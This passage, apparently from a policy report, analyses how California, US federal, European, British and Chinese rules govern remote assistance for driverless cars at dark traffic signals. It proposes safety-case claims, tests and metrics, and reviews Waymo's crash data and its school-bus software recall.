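The CPUC's requirements still apply alongside the new rules, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). They include a passenger safety plan, which a company must update before it materially changes its service. Waymo submitted an update five weeks after the blackout. In its *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), Waymo described a team that rehearses for events affecting riders and the fleet, and said it was exploring closer coordination with local emergency managers. The commission's staff approved the update with effect from 14 August,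 according to the CPUC's *Staff Review and Disposition* (2026).

### Remote staff in California

The rules treat advisers and drivers differently. These are the main requirements in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which also apply to commercial services:

| Requirement | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| DMV permit for each person | No | Yes |
| Driving licence | Valid licence | Valid licence, held for at least three years |
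| Driving record | No set standard | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash causing injury or death, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years |
| Training | Certified for each type of request | Certified for each driving task |
| Fatigue | No set requirement | Company must describe how it assesses and reduces the risk |

An earlier draft required permits for assistants too. Commenters objected that assistants do not drive, and the California DMV agreed. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it added that individual permits would be a burden because these workers change jobs often. This reasoning is sound for an assistant who reports whether a lamp is lit, but weaker for one who approves a plan to enter the intersection. An assistant in either role can make a dangerous mistake when tired.

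The DMV accepts foreign driving licences, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo's agents in the Philippines can therefore qualify.

Besides advising a car, remote assistants must be able to bring it to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. An emergency official may need this, even though stopping a car inside an intersection is dangerous.

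State senators considered further requirements in 2026. The California Senate Transportation Committee's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) described SB 1246 in April as including rules for remote assistants, remote drivers and local technicians who deal with incidents.

### What the car must do without an answer

Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must continuously monitor the link to each driverless car and use a redundant communications network. The company must also describe what the car can do if the link fails or deteriorates, and explain how the car stops safely after a dangerous failure of its automated driving system, moving out of traffic lanes where practicable.

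These provisions do not specifically address the situation that delayed Waymo's cars in the blackout, when the connection worked but no agent was free. A company must tell the DMV how it decides the number of agents to have available, but the rules set no minimum. Its safety case must cover agents' response times and the average and maximum delay on the link, but the rules do not require agents to respond within a set time.

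The definition of a minimal risk condition leaves another gap because it does not specify where the car should stop. Smith proposed a stop outside active lanes as the minimum requirement, but California has not adopted it.

The DMV now collects reports on "vehicle immobilizations", which state how long each one lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. A stop counts as an immobilisation only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, on site or remotely. A car could block a lane for 40 minutes, receive an agent's answer and drive away without appearing in these reports. Most of Waymo's stoppages in the blackout ended with the car driving on, so the CPUC's count of stops lasting at least two minutes is a much better source for judging remote assistance.

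### Calls and emergency orders

AB 1777, as published by FindLaw, requires the company to answer its emergency line within 30 seconds. An emergency official beside a car must be able to reach a remote operator just as quickly through the car's speaker and microphone. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

A 53-minute wait like the one during the blackout would now be a clear violation, but an operator could answer in ten seconds and then spend half an hour trying to move the car.

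Officials can also send an emergency geofencing message, which identifies an area that driverless cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet, but the statute sets no deadline for the cars to leave. A car stuck at a dark signal may receive the order and not move.

In its announcement, the DMV describes a stricter duty, under which cars already in the area must leave and no others may enter. It warns that violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension. However, the DMV had changed its draft definition to match the statute after commenters objected that the draft went too far. A company whose cars stayed in the area could therefore argue that it met its duty by sending the order on time.

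The law also requires companies to give firefighters and police access to a manual override, but only in cars that have one. The DMV added the words "if it is equipped" after commenters raised concerns about vehicles without a steering wheel.

### Who answers for a red light in California

Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. That date comes from the regulation; the legislative committee's briefing gives 1 January. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review.

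A notice is much weaker than an ordinary traffic ticket. It carries no set fine or points, and the committee found it unclear what the DMV would do with one. Under the statute, in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, a notice also creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may dispute it.

The DMV's rules list running a red light as an example of unsafe driving about which it may demand information quickly. It can then cut the size of the fleet, limit where or when the cars drive, or require a person on board. Under the 2018 rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars repeatedly blocked streets in 2023, it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet.

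The standard notice records the alleged violation, the place and time, and whether the automated technology was engaged, but it has no required entry for a remote agent's answer. If an agent wrongly told a car that a light was not red, the DMV would probably have to ask the company for its logs to find out. The manufacturer receives the notice even when the agent made the mistake, so responsibility does not shift to the agent. Manufacturers must also show that they can pay court judgments for injury or damage from collisions their cars cause.

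### Federal law in the United States

Federal regulators oversee vehicle safety, while states control licences and most traffic rules. NHTSA can investigate defects, oversee recalls and require crash reports, but a car that blocks a lane for an hour without a crash may never appear in the federal crash data. No federal standard sets qualifications for robotaxi companies' remote assistants, limits how long they can take to respond, or specifies what the car must do if they don't respond.

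On 31 March 2026, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' remote assistance. He accepted that remote agents could be an important safeguard, but objected that the companies would not disclose how often agents help. An investigation could obtain more information than his letters did, because NHTSA, unlike a single senator, can compel companies to provide it.

The BUILD America 250 Act, if Congress passes it, would set conditions for remote staff who drive trucks. Those conditions would not cover a robotaxi company's agent who only confirms that a signal is dark.

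### The European Union, Germany and Switzerland

European regulators approve a vehicle type before it goes on the road, whereas American federal law relies more on manufacturers' own assessments. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. According to Kröger and Brettin, the automated driving system must start a minimal risk manoeuvre if it reaches the limits of its operational design domain or gets stuck. Where the safety concept relies on a remote operator, the vehicle must provide views of its interior and surroundings.

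The regulation requires confirmation that the cause of the stop has gone before a trip resumes, but otherwise leaves the procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual. Kröger and Brettin criticise the regulation for giving no detail on partial failures, such as the loss of a backup power supply, or on removing a car that cannot resume its trip.

Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021, requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the autonomous driving function and approve manoeuvres. When the car cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must enter a minimal risk condition and propose ways to proceed. The supervisor assesses the proposal and may approve it if the data are good enough and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must refuse it.

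Kröger and Brettin add that the supervisor must suggest an alternative if the stationary vehicle requests one. The supervisor needs technical training, instruction from the manufacturer and a suitable driving licence. This role is more demanding than answering a question about a lamp. It may also be unnecessary at an ordinary dark signal, because German law already requires the car to follow the priority signs.

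The Act requires the supervisor to assess a proposed manoeuvre as soon as the system displays it, but sets no limit in seconds. If the radio link fails, the car must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The German definition of that condition, which is closer to Smith's floor than California's, requires the car to stop in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on.

If a car runs a red light and causes damage, its registered keeper is liable even if the keeper is not at fault. The Act does not make the supervisor a driver, so it is unclear who would receive a fine meant for the person behind the wheel. The supervisor could still be responsible for failing in their own duties. Since December 2025, a separate ordinance has allowed remote driving under a permit. Wolf and colleagues had to leave remote driving out of their German design.

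Switzerland has allowed driverless vehicles on approved routes since March 2025. Its operators also check manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes, but the rules for moving a stranded vehicle are stricter. If the ADS cannot leave the minimal risk condition, only what Kröger and Brettin call a "remote driver present on site" may move the vehicle. This probably means someone standing nearby with a portable control. If so, a distant operator could help a working car cross at a dark signal but could not drive a faulty one out of the intersection. As in Germany, the keeper is liable for damage regardless of fault.

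### Great Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for how the vehicle drives. For journeys with nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems. A vehicle does not count as driving itself if somebody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A remote agent who only answers occasional questions would probably not count as monitoring it in this way.

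The Act leaves most operating details, including any response time, to secondary rules and licence conditions. As of June 2025, the government planned to bring the full system, including operator licensing, into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

Under the full system, regulators could investigate a car that ran a red light and fine the company responsible. If the car injured somebody, the insurer would normally pay first under a 2018 Act and could then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

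In the meantime, companies can use BSI Flex 1887, a British standards document, for their remote staff. Kröger and Brettin say it sets requirements for remote operators and the organisations that employ them. The standard is voluntary, so not following it is not in itself illegal unless a regulator or contract makes it binding.

### China's staffing ratio

Safety guidelines that China's Ministry of Transport issued in 2023 allow fully driverless taxis to use remote safety officers in designated areas if the city government consents. The guidelines require at least one officer for every three vehicles. These officers have a broader safety role than Waymo's agents, so the two groups are not directly comparable.

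Liability rules also exist at city level. Under Shenzhen's 2022 regulations, if a fully driverless car breaks a traffic rule with no driver on board, police deal with its owner or manager.

More remote staff would probably not have prevented the Wuhan stoppage, which police attributed to a system malfunction.

### Two minutes at a dark signal

Suppose a car has stopped at a dark signal, its connection works, and no agent has answered for two minutes.

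| Place | Legal position after two minutes |
|---|---|
| California | The missing answer breaks no specific time limit, but the stop may count as a stoppage event |
| US federal law | No duty to answer, and no crash to report |
| European Union | If the car is stuck, it must start a minimal risk manoeuvre |
| Germany | The supervisor may have breached a duty if the car had proposed a manoeuvre; a stuck car must stop in the safest possible place |
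| Switzerland | An operator can approve a manoeuvre, but a car that cannot move itself needs somebody on site |
| Great Britain | Under the full system, the result would depend on the company's authorisation and licence |
| China | The ratio should make long waits rarer, but does not decide what the car does next |

In California, an officer could issue a notice for blocking traffic. The Vehicle Code forbids a driver to stop in a way that blocks normal traffic, unless the stop is necessary for safety or to obey the law. The company would reply that uncertainty made the stop necessary. This argument is persuasive while other drivers are taking their turns, but less so once the road has been clear several times and a competent driver would have gone.

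The European approach depends on when a waiting car counts as "stuck". A company could call the wait an ordinary temporary stop, as ISO 23793-1 allows in some conditions, and so delay the duty to start a fallback. If the law treated a long-unanswered request as a lost connection, the car would have to look for the safest place to stop under Germany's definition, instead of staying in its lane.

### Staffing ratios, time limits and outcomes

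The best argument for a staffing ratio is that an inspector can check it before anything goes wrong. It also prevents a company from saving money by staffing only for an average day. But the right ratio depends on how often cars need help. In the earlier queue model, a lasting queue forms unless

*N*/*c* ≤ 1 + *d*/*s*

where *N*/*c* is the number of cars per agent, *d* is the driving time between requests and *s* is the time an agent spends on each. If each request takes one minute, the limits are:

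| Driving time between requests | Most cars per agent |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 5 |
| 20 minutes | 21 |
| 42 minutes | 43 |
| 80 minutes | 81 |

A company needs some spare capacity below these limits because requests do not arrive evenly. China's ratio of one person for every three cars would prevent a lasting queue in every row. Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty to meet that ratio with the 3,000 cars it had in February, instead of about 70. Its own ratio of roughly one to 43 works only if each car can drive for at least 42 minutes between requests, even in a blackout.

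A fixed ratio also gives companies less reason to improve their software. If better software cut requests for assistance by 90%, a company would still have to employ the same number of agents. A regulator could lower the requirement as the evidence improved, but it would need reliable data on requests, which companies have been reluctant to disclose.

A response-time limit comes closer to measuring what matters on the road, and a company can meet it by either hiring agents or reducing requests. But a company could answer 99% of a year's requests within 30 seconds and still miss the limit for every request in a blackout, because a surge adds so little to the year's total. The limit should therefore apply to each hour, or to every request, as California's limit for emergency calls does.

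A strict time limit can also encourage agents to answer before they have looked properly. At a traffic signal, a wrong "not red" after five seconds is worse than a correct answer after ten. A regulator that sets a limit should therefore measure accuracy as well.

Outcome-based rules would limit the harm directly, for instance by capping how long a car may block a lane. The company could comply by hiring more staff, improving its software or programming cars to pull over. Such a rule would also cover a car that received a prompt but useless answer from a remote operator. The DMV used a related argument for its safety-case rules. It noted that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so it required companies to explain their chosen methods and did not prescribe one itself.

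Under outcome rules, regulators often learn of a failure only after it has caused harm. A company may go years without a major blackout, so a clean record is little evidence of how it would handle one. A cap on blocking could also make cars more likely to enter intersections under uncertainty. Regulators would have to combine the cap with serious penalties for running red lights, which California's notices do not provide.

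For an established fleet, a limit on lane blocking seems better than a permanent staffing ratio, if the limit applies during emergencies and the company must show in advance that it can handle a surge in requests for help. A temporary ratio makes more sense for a new service, because neither the company nor the regulator yet knows how often its cars will need help.

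## Building and testing the safety case

California requires driverless-car companies to submit a safety case but lets them choose how to build it. One established method, which Bloomfield and colleagues use in their templates, combines claims, evidence and arguments. A claim states something about the system, evidence is the facts that bear on it, and an argument explains why the evidence is good enough. A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for any test to confirm or refute, so engineers break it into narrower claims until they can check each one directly.

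People testing a safety case look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it, such as a bystander's video of a car entering an intersection on red or a test that used only clean, bright signal lamps.

### A safety case for dark signals

A useful top claim specifies a place, a condition and a limit. For a robotaxi service in California, it could be:

*When a car sees no lit lamp at a mapped signal, it enters against a working red light or an officer's order less than once in 10,000 approaches. It never blocks a live lane for more than two minutes, even if a whole district loses power.*

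The limits are illustrative, and a company would have to justify its own. Five subclaims support the top claim:

| Subclaim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition: the ADS can tell a dark signal from a working one it has failed to see | Recorded approaches to both kinds, labelled by people, including at night and in glare | Misses that cluster in low sun; a map that omits a moved signal |
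| Fallback: a car with no answer crosses on its own evidence or gets out of the lane | Closed-course runs with the link cut and with agents not replying | Streets with no kerb space; a stop inside the intersection |
| Remote answers: a wrong or late answer very rarely sends a car into traffic | Agents' error rate on recorded scenes; tests with planted wrong answers | Two agents misled by the same picture; a question about two facts at once |
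| Surge capacity: waits stay short when every signal in a district fails | An unannounced exercise with the staff on shift | A request at every signal; a control centre that loses its own power |
| Recovery: somebody can quickly move a car that is stuck | Timed retrievals in heavy traffic; trials of the manual override | Crews caught in the same jam; an override that needs the company's network |

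The five subclaims together must be enough to establish the top claim. Bloomfield and colleagues justify this kind of step with a "side claim". Here the side claim may be the weakest part of the case, because the subclaims affect one another. For example, a car that waits for an answer whenever it is unsure will make fewer wrongful entries, but it lengthens the queue for every other car.

Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case, which tries to refute the claim. A small team with no stake in the launch date could argue that the fleet will block an ambulance in the next power cut, then check whether the company's evidence rules this out.

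### UL 4600, ISO 21448 and the place of remote staff

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) is the third edition of UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. The case must cover infrastructure, services and support processes that materially affect safety, even if they are not normally considered part of a vehicle. If a car's behaviour at a dark signal depends on remote agents, the case should therefore include the agents, their screens, the mobile network and the control centre's power supply.

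A company that claims its agents have no safety-critical role, as the AVSC's guidance states, should be able to show that its cars stay safe both when they get no answer and when they get the worst possible answer. If it cannot, it needs evidence that the agents are reliable. Waymo would find it hard to defend this claim, because its filing on the San Francisco blackout describes agents who verify "that it is safe and appropriate to proceed through the intersection".

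SAE's definition of remote assistance covers situations the ADS "cannot manage", which Brettin and colleagues argue can lead to unreasonable risk. Australia's National Transport Commission lists the risks that remote operation can add, including lost connections, cyberattacks, disruption at the control centre and operators who cannot do the job properly, and each of these is a possible defeater in the safety case.

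UL 4600 is less suited to remote driving because it does not cover the risk that human operators add or remove when they drive a vehicle or are responsible for monitoring it. Tesla would therefore need another method to show that its remote drivers are safe, even at 10 miles per hour.

According to UL, the standard also sets neither pass/fail criteria nor an acceptable level of risk. It requires an independent assessor, who can work for the company, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, and the company does not have to publish its contents. An outsider can therefore learn from conformity that the case is complete and traceable, but not how often the cars block a lane.

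ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a function works correctly but is inadequate, as *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts. Most problems at signals fall under ISO 21448. Waymo attributed the red-light crossing in Dallas to a dim lamp, not a broken camera, and during the blackout its confirmation checks worked as designed. Testing only for faults would have missed both problems.

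### Seven tests

Since UL 4600 sets no thresholds, the pass criteria below are proposals:

| Test | What the testers do | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Dimmed lamp | Dim a red lamp in steps, by day, at night and in low sun | No car enters on red in 3,000 varied approaches |
| One lit head | Light one red head for the car's lane and leave the others dark | The car obeys the lit head every time |
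| Hidden officer | Have an officer order the car to stop, then hide the officer behind a truck for 5 to 90 seconds | The car stays until there is positive evidence that the order is over, and asks for help if the wait is long |
| Wrong answer | Have an agent report "no lamp lit" when the signal is red | The car stays if its cameras can see the red, and otherwise waits for a second agent |
| Delayed answer | Hold the answer for 10, 60 or 180 seconds and change the signal meanwhile | The car discards every expired answer and is out of the lane within two minutes |
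| Lost link | Cut the connection on the approach, at the line and halfway across | The car finishes any crossing it has started, and otherwise crosses on its own evidence or leaves the lane within two minutes |
| District outage | Simulate 800 cars and 100 dark signals, with real agents on an ordinary shift and no warning | In every ten-minute period, 99% of requests get an answer within 30 seconds, and no car blocks a lane for more than two minutes |

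A car that never moved would pass the first four tests. The testers should therefore mix in runs where the signal really is dark and nobody is directing traffic, and require the car to cross within, say, 30 seconds of its turn.

Completing 3,000 runs without an error shows only that the true error rate is below about 1 in 1,000, which may not be low enough. If dimmed red lamps account for one in ten of the approaches where a car sees no light, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would use up the top claim's whole allowance of 1 in 10,000. The company would need many more runs, most of them in simulation. Software that darkens a lamp in a recorded image may not reproduce glare or a pulsing LED, so the testers should repeat a sample of the runs with real lamps and compare the results.

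The hidden-officer test reproduces the fault behind recall 26E087. The time behind the truck has to vary, or a car could pass just by having a slightly longer timer.

Cutting the remote connection while a vehicle is halfway across an intersection tests whether its fallback behaviour suits its location. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) includes "a safe and comfortable stop" after a lost connection among the functions a vehicle may need. This is easy to get wrong, because the vehicle should not stop in the middle of an intersection.

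The district exercise needs real agents because simulated ones respond at whatever speed the programmer assumes. The agents can work through recorded scenes with known answers, so the exercise can also show whether they make more mistakes under pressure. Their supervisors should not know the date in advance. The exercise should include calls from mock emergency dispatchers, and at least one run should cut the power to part of the control centre.

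### What to measure on the road

| Measure | Definition | A misleading way to count |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per mile | All requests for help, divided by driverless miles | Omitting requests that the car withdrew |
| Requests per abnormal signal | Requests about a signal, divided by approaches to abnormal signals | Including only signals that the car recognised as abnormal |
| 99th-percentile response time | The time within which 99% of requests get an answer, measured until the answer reaches the car | Omitting requests that nobody answered |
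| Wrong-answer rate | Wrong answers as a share of all answers, from a random sample that reviewers check | Reviewing only answers that led to a complaint |
| Minutes of lane obstruction | Time a car spends stationary in a live lane after a competent driver would have moved | Including only cars that staff had to retrieve |
| Red-light entries | Entries against a red light per million approaches to working signals | Including only entries that ended in a crash |

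The number of assistance requests per mile is a poor measure of how a fleet handles dark signals. Waymo's cars made about one remote assistance stop for every 200 miles in California, according to state data. Suppose a car meets a dark signal once every 20,000 miles (an invented figure) and asks for help each time. Those requests would add about 1% to the total. A fleet that asks at every dark signal would therefore report nearly the same rate per mile as one that asks at one in 20, although a blackout would overwhelm the first fleet and might cause no queue of requests in the second.

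Leaving out unanswered requests can also make response times look too short. For example, agents might answer 900 requests within 10 seconds and leave another 100 unanswered, so that those cars wait 20 minutes for a crew. The 99th percentile response time would then be at most 10 seconds for the answered requests, but at least 20 minutes for all requests.

The company should report false "no lamp lit" and false "red" answers separately, and calculate the response time for each hour.

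### The figures that companies withhold

According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies that replied to him declined to disclose how often their remote agents intervene. His staff argue that the public needs this figure to judge how autonomous the cars are.

Several companies treated operating details as trade secrets. A competitor could use intervention rates to infer how good the software is and how much the service costs to run. It is also reasonable to worry that people would misread the rates. Waymo's cars send requests even when they could confidently proceed, so a high rate does not prove that they can't drive without help.

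Neither reason justifies withholding the figures from regulators, who can keep them confidential. The risk of misreading is a reason to publish more detail, such as the share of requests that changed what the car did. The figures are also already partly public, since anyone can count Waymo's remote assistance stops from data that California publishes.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) shows what a regulator can demand. It came out of the agency's investigation into Waymo cars passing school buses. NHTSA defined the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle", and asked for:

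- the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed
- the time at which each driverless car involved in an incident requested help
- video of any remote assistance during an incident
- the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus
- the measures and criteria Waymo used to assess safety

The number of encounters matters because 20 violations in 1,000 encounters would be far worse than 20 in a million. A regulator could ask for the same items for dark signals, with questions about abnormal signals instead of stopped buses.

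### What 7,000 crossings can prove

Waymo reported that its cars "successfully" crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. If none of these crossings was a wrongful entry, and each had the same independent chance *p* of being one, the 3/*n* rule used earlier gives an upper bound on *p* of 3/7,000, or about 1 in 2,300. The rule works because the chance of no wrongful entries in *n* crossings is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* (ln 0.05 ≈ −3).

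The true rate could be far lower, but the data could not rule out a rate of 1 in 2,500, which would mean about three wrongful entries on another day like that one.

Waymo did not define "successfully". The word could mean that the car reached the far side without a crash, that it also obeyed the law, or that it did so without help. A car that blocked a lane for 20 minutes and then crossed might count as a success. So might one that pulled out of turn and forced another driver to brake. The bound rises quickly if the total includes even a few wrongful entries:

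| Wrongful entries among 7,000 crossings | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 3 | 1 in 900 |
| 10 | 1 in 410 |

The crossings were not independent either, since many of the cars must have crossed the same intersections. If a parked van hid the cross street at one corner, every car that came that way had the same poor view.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* is the correlation within it. Suppose the cars crossed 100 intersections 70 times each, with a correlation of 0.1. The divisor is then 7.9, so the 7,000 crossings carry about as much information as 890 independent ones, and the bound becomes about 1 in 300.

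A more basic limit is that all of these signals were dark, so the crossings can show whether cars stopped, took turns and gave way, but not how often a car mistakes a working red light for a dark one. To measure that, the company needs data from approaches where its cars failed to see a working signal, including signals that had just regained power.

### Crash rates and blocked lanes

Waymo's overall crash record is much stronger evidence. In September 2026 Waymo reported that in 270 million driverless miles through the end of June, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. It estimated the difference at 841 injury-causing crashes, which implies that its cars had roughly 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,025.

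An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same areas. It reviewed descriptions of 977 incidents involving several companies and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

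Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied by city, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than human drivers', but Waymo's rate there was based on only two crashes.

Waymo's rate of side-on and angled crashes, the kind a car is most likely to cause by wrongly entering a signalled intersection, was 61% lower than that of human drivers. Its rate of being hit from behind, a risk for cars that stop unexpectedly, was 40% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so there may be no real difference.

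These figures still provide little evidence about dark signals, because cars encounter them so rarely. Suppose one crossing in 1,000 were wrongful and one wrongful entry in 50 ended in a crash. In 7,000 crossings, there would be about seven wrongful entries but an 87% chance of no crash. The federal data also can't be used to determine what agents contributed, because they list no operator for any of Waymo's driverless crashes in the IIHS sample, even though the company uses remote assistance.

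Teoh and colleagues warn that a crash rate below that of human drivers does not by itself make a service safe, because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. In addition, nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury.

Crash rates also leave out delays, such as the ambulance arriving 40 minutes late during the blackout and the 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Koopman has argued that companies' safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down traffic jams and unusual cases.

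Preventing hundreds of injury crashes probably outweighs the harm from blocked lanes so far. But Waymo should still reduce the blockages, since it can do so without making its cars more likely to crash. The company should publish the number of minutes its cars block lanes together with its crash rates, and report delays to emergency vehicles separately.

### Checking that a fix works

One software update can invalidate a safety case. Waymo's school bus recall, 25E084, stemmed from a release dated 20 August 2025. Its cars already had features to keep them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to the recall report filed with NHTSA, the release changed how the ADS predicts other road users' behaviour. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way.

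The features had not caused this behaviour before the release. The behaviour came from their interaction with the new predictions, so testing the predictions alone could easily have missed it. The same could happen at a dark signal if, for example, an update made cars more likely to clear the way for an ambulance. A company should therefore repeat its signal tests after every major release, even if the release does not change signal recognition.

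Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but no collisions.

Waymo said it believed the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had told it about software updates. Some of these may have involved cars that did not yet have the final version, since the rollout took 12 days. The delay cannot explain every later case, though. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, a school district spokesperson said Austin had issued a 20th citation after Waymo said the problem was fixed.

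In the January case that the NTSB is investigating, a remote agent wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals. The recall remedy changed the rules for when a car moves to avoid blocking other vehicles, but this would not correct a wrong answer from an agent. The same dangerous behaviour can therefore recur even after a company completely fixes one of its causes.

NHTSA's November 2026 recall query, an inquiry into the fix, covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that most of the incidents came after the update, so the agency will also look for the causes of those later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

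Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires somebody to record and report the violation. A better measure would be illegal passes per 10,000 encounters with a stopped school bus, counted from the cars' own recordings before and after the update.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fault caused one illegal pass in every 500 encounters with stopped buses and the company wants to show a tenfold improvement. It would need about 15,000 encounters without a violation. If the fleet meets 300 stopped buses each school day, this would take 50 school days, or ten weeks. On these figures, Waymo could not have had enough evidence when it decided on the recall in early December 2025.

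Cars probably meet police officers directing traffic less often than they meet school buses, so Waymo's hand-signal update will take longer to verify. Until its cars have met enough officers, Waymo could route them around intersections where it knows officers are directing traffic, and have staff review every recording in which a car stops for an officer and then moves.
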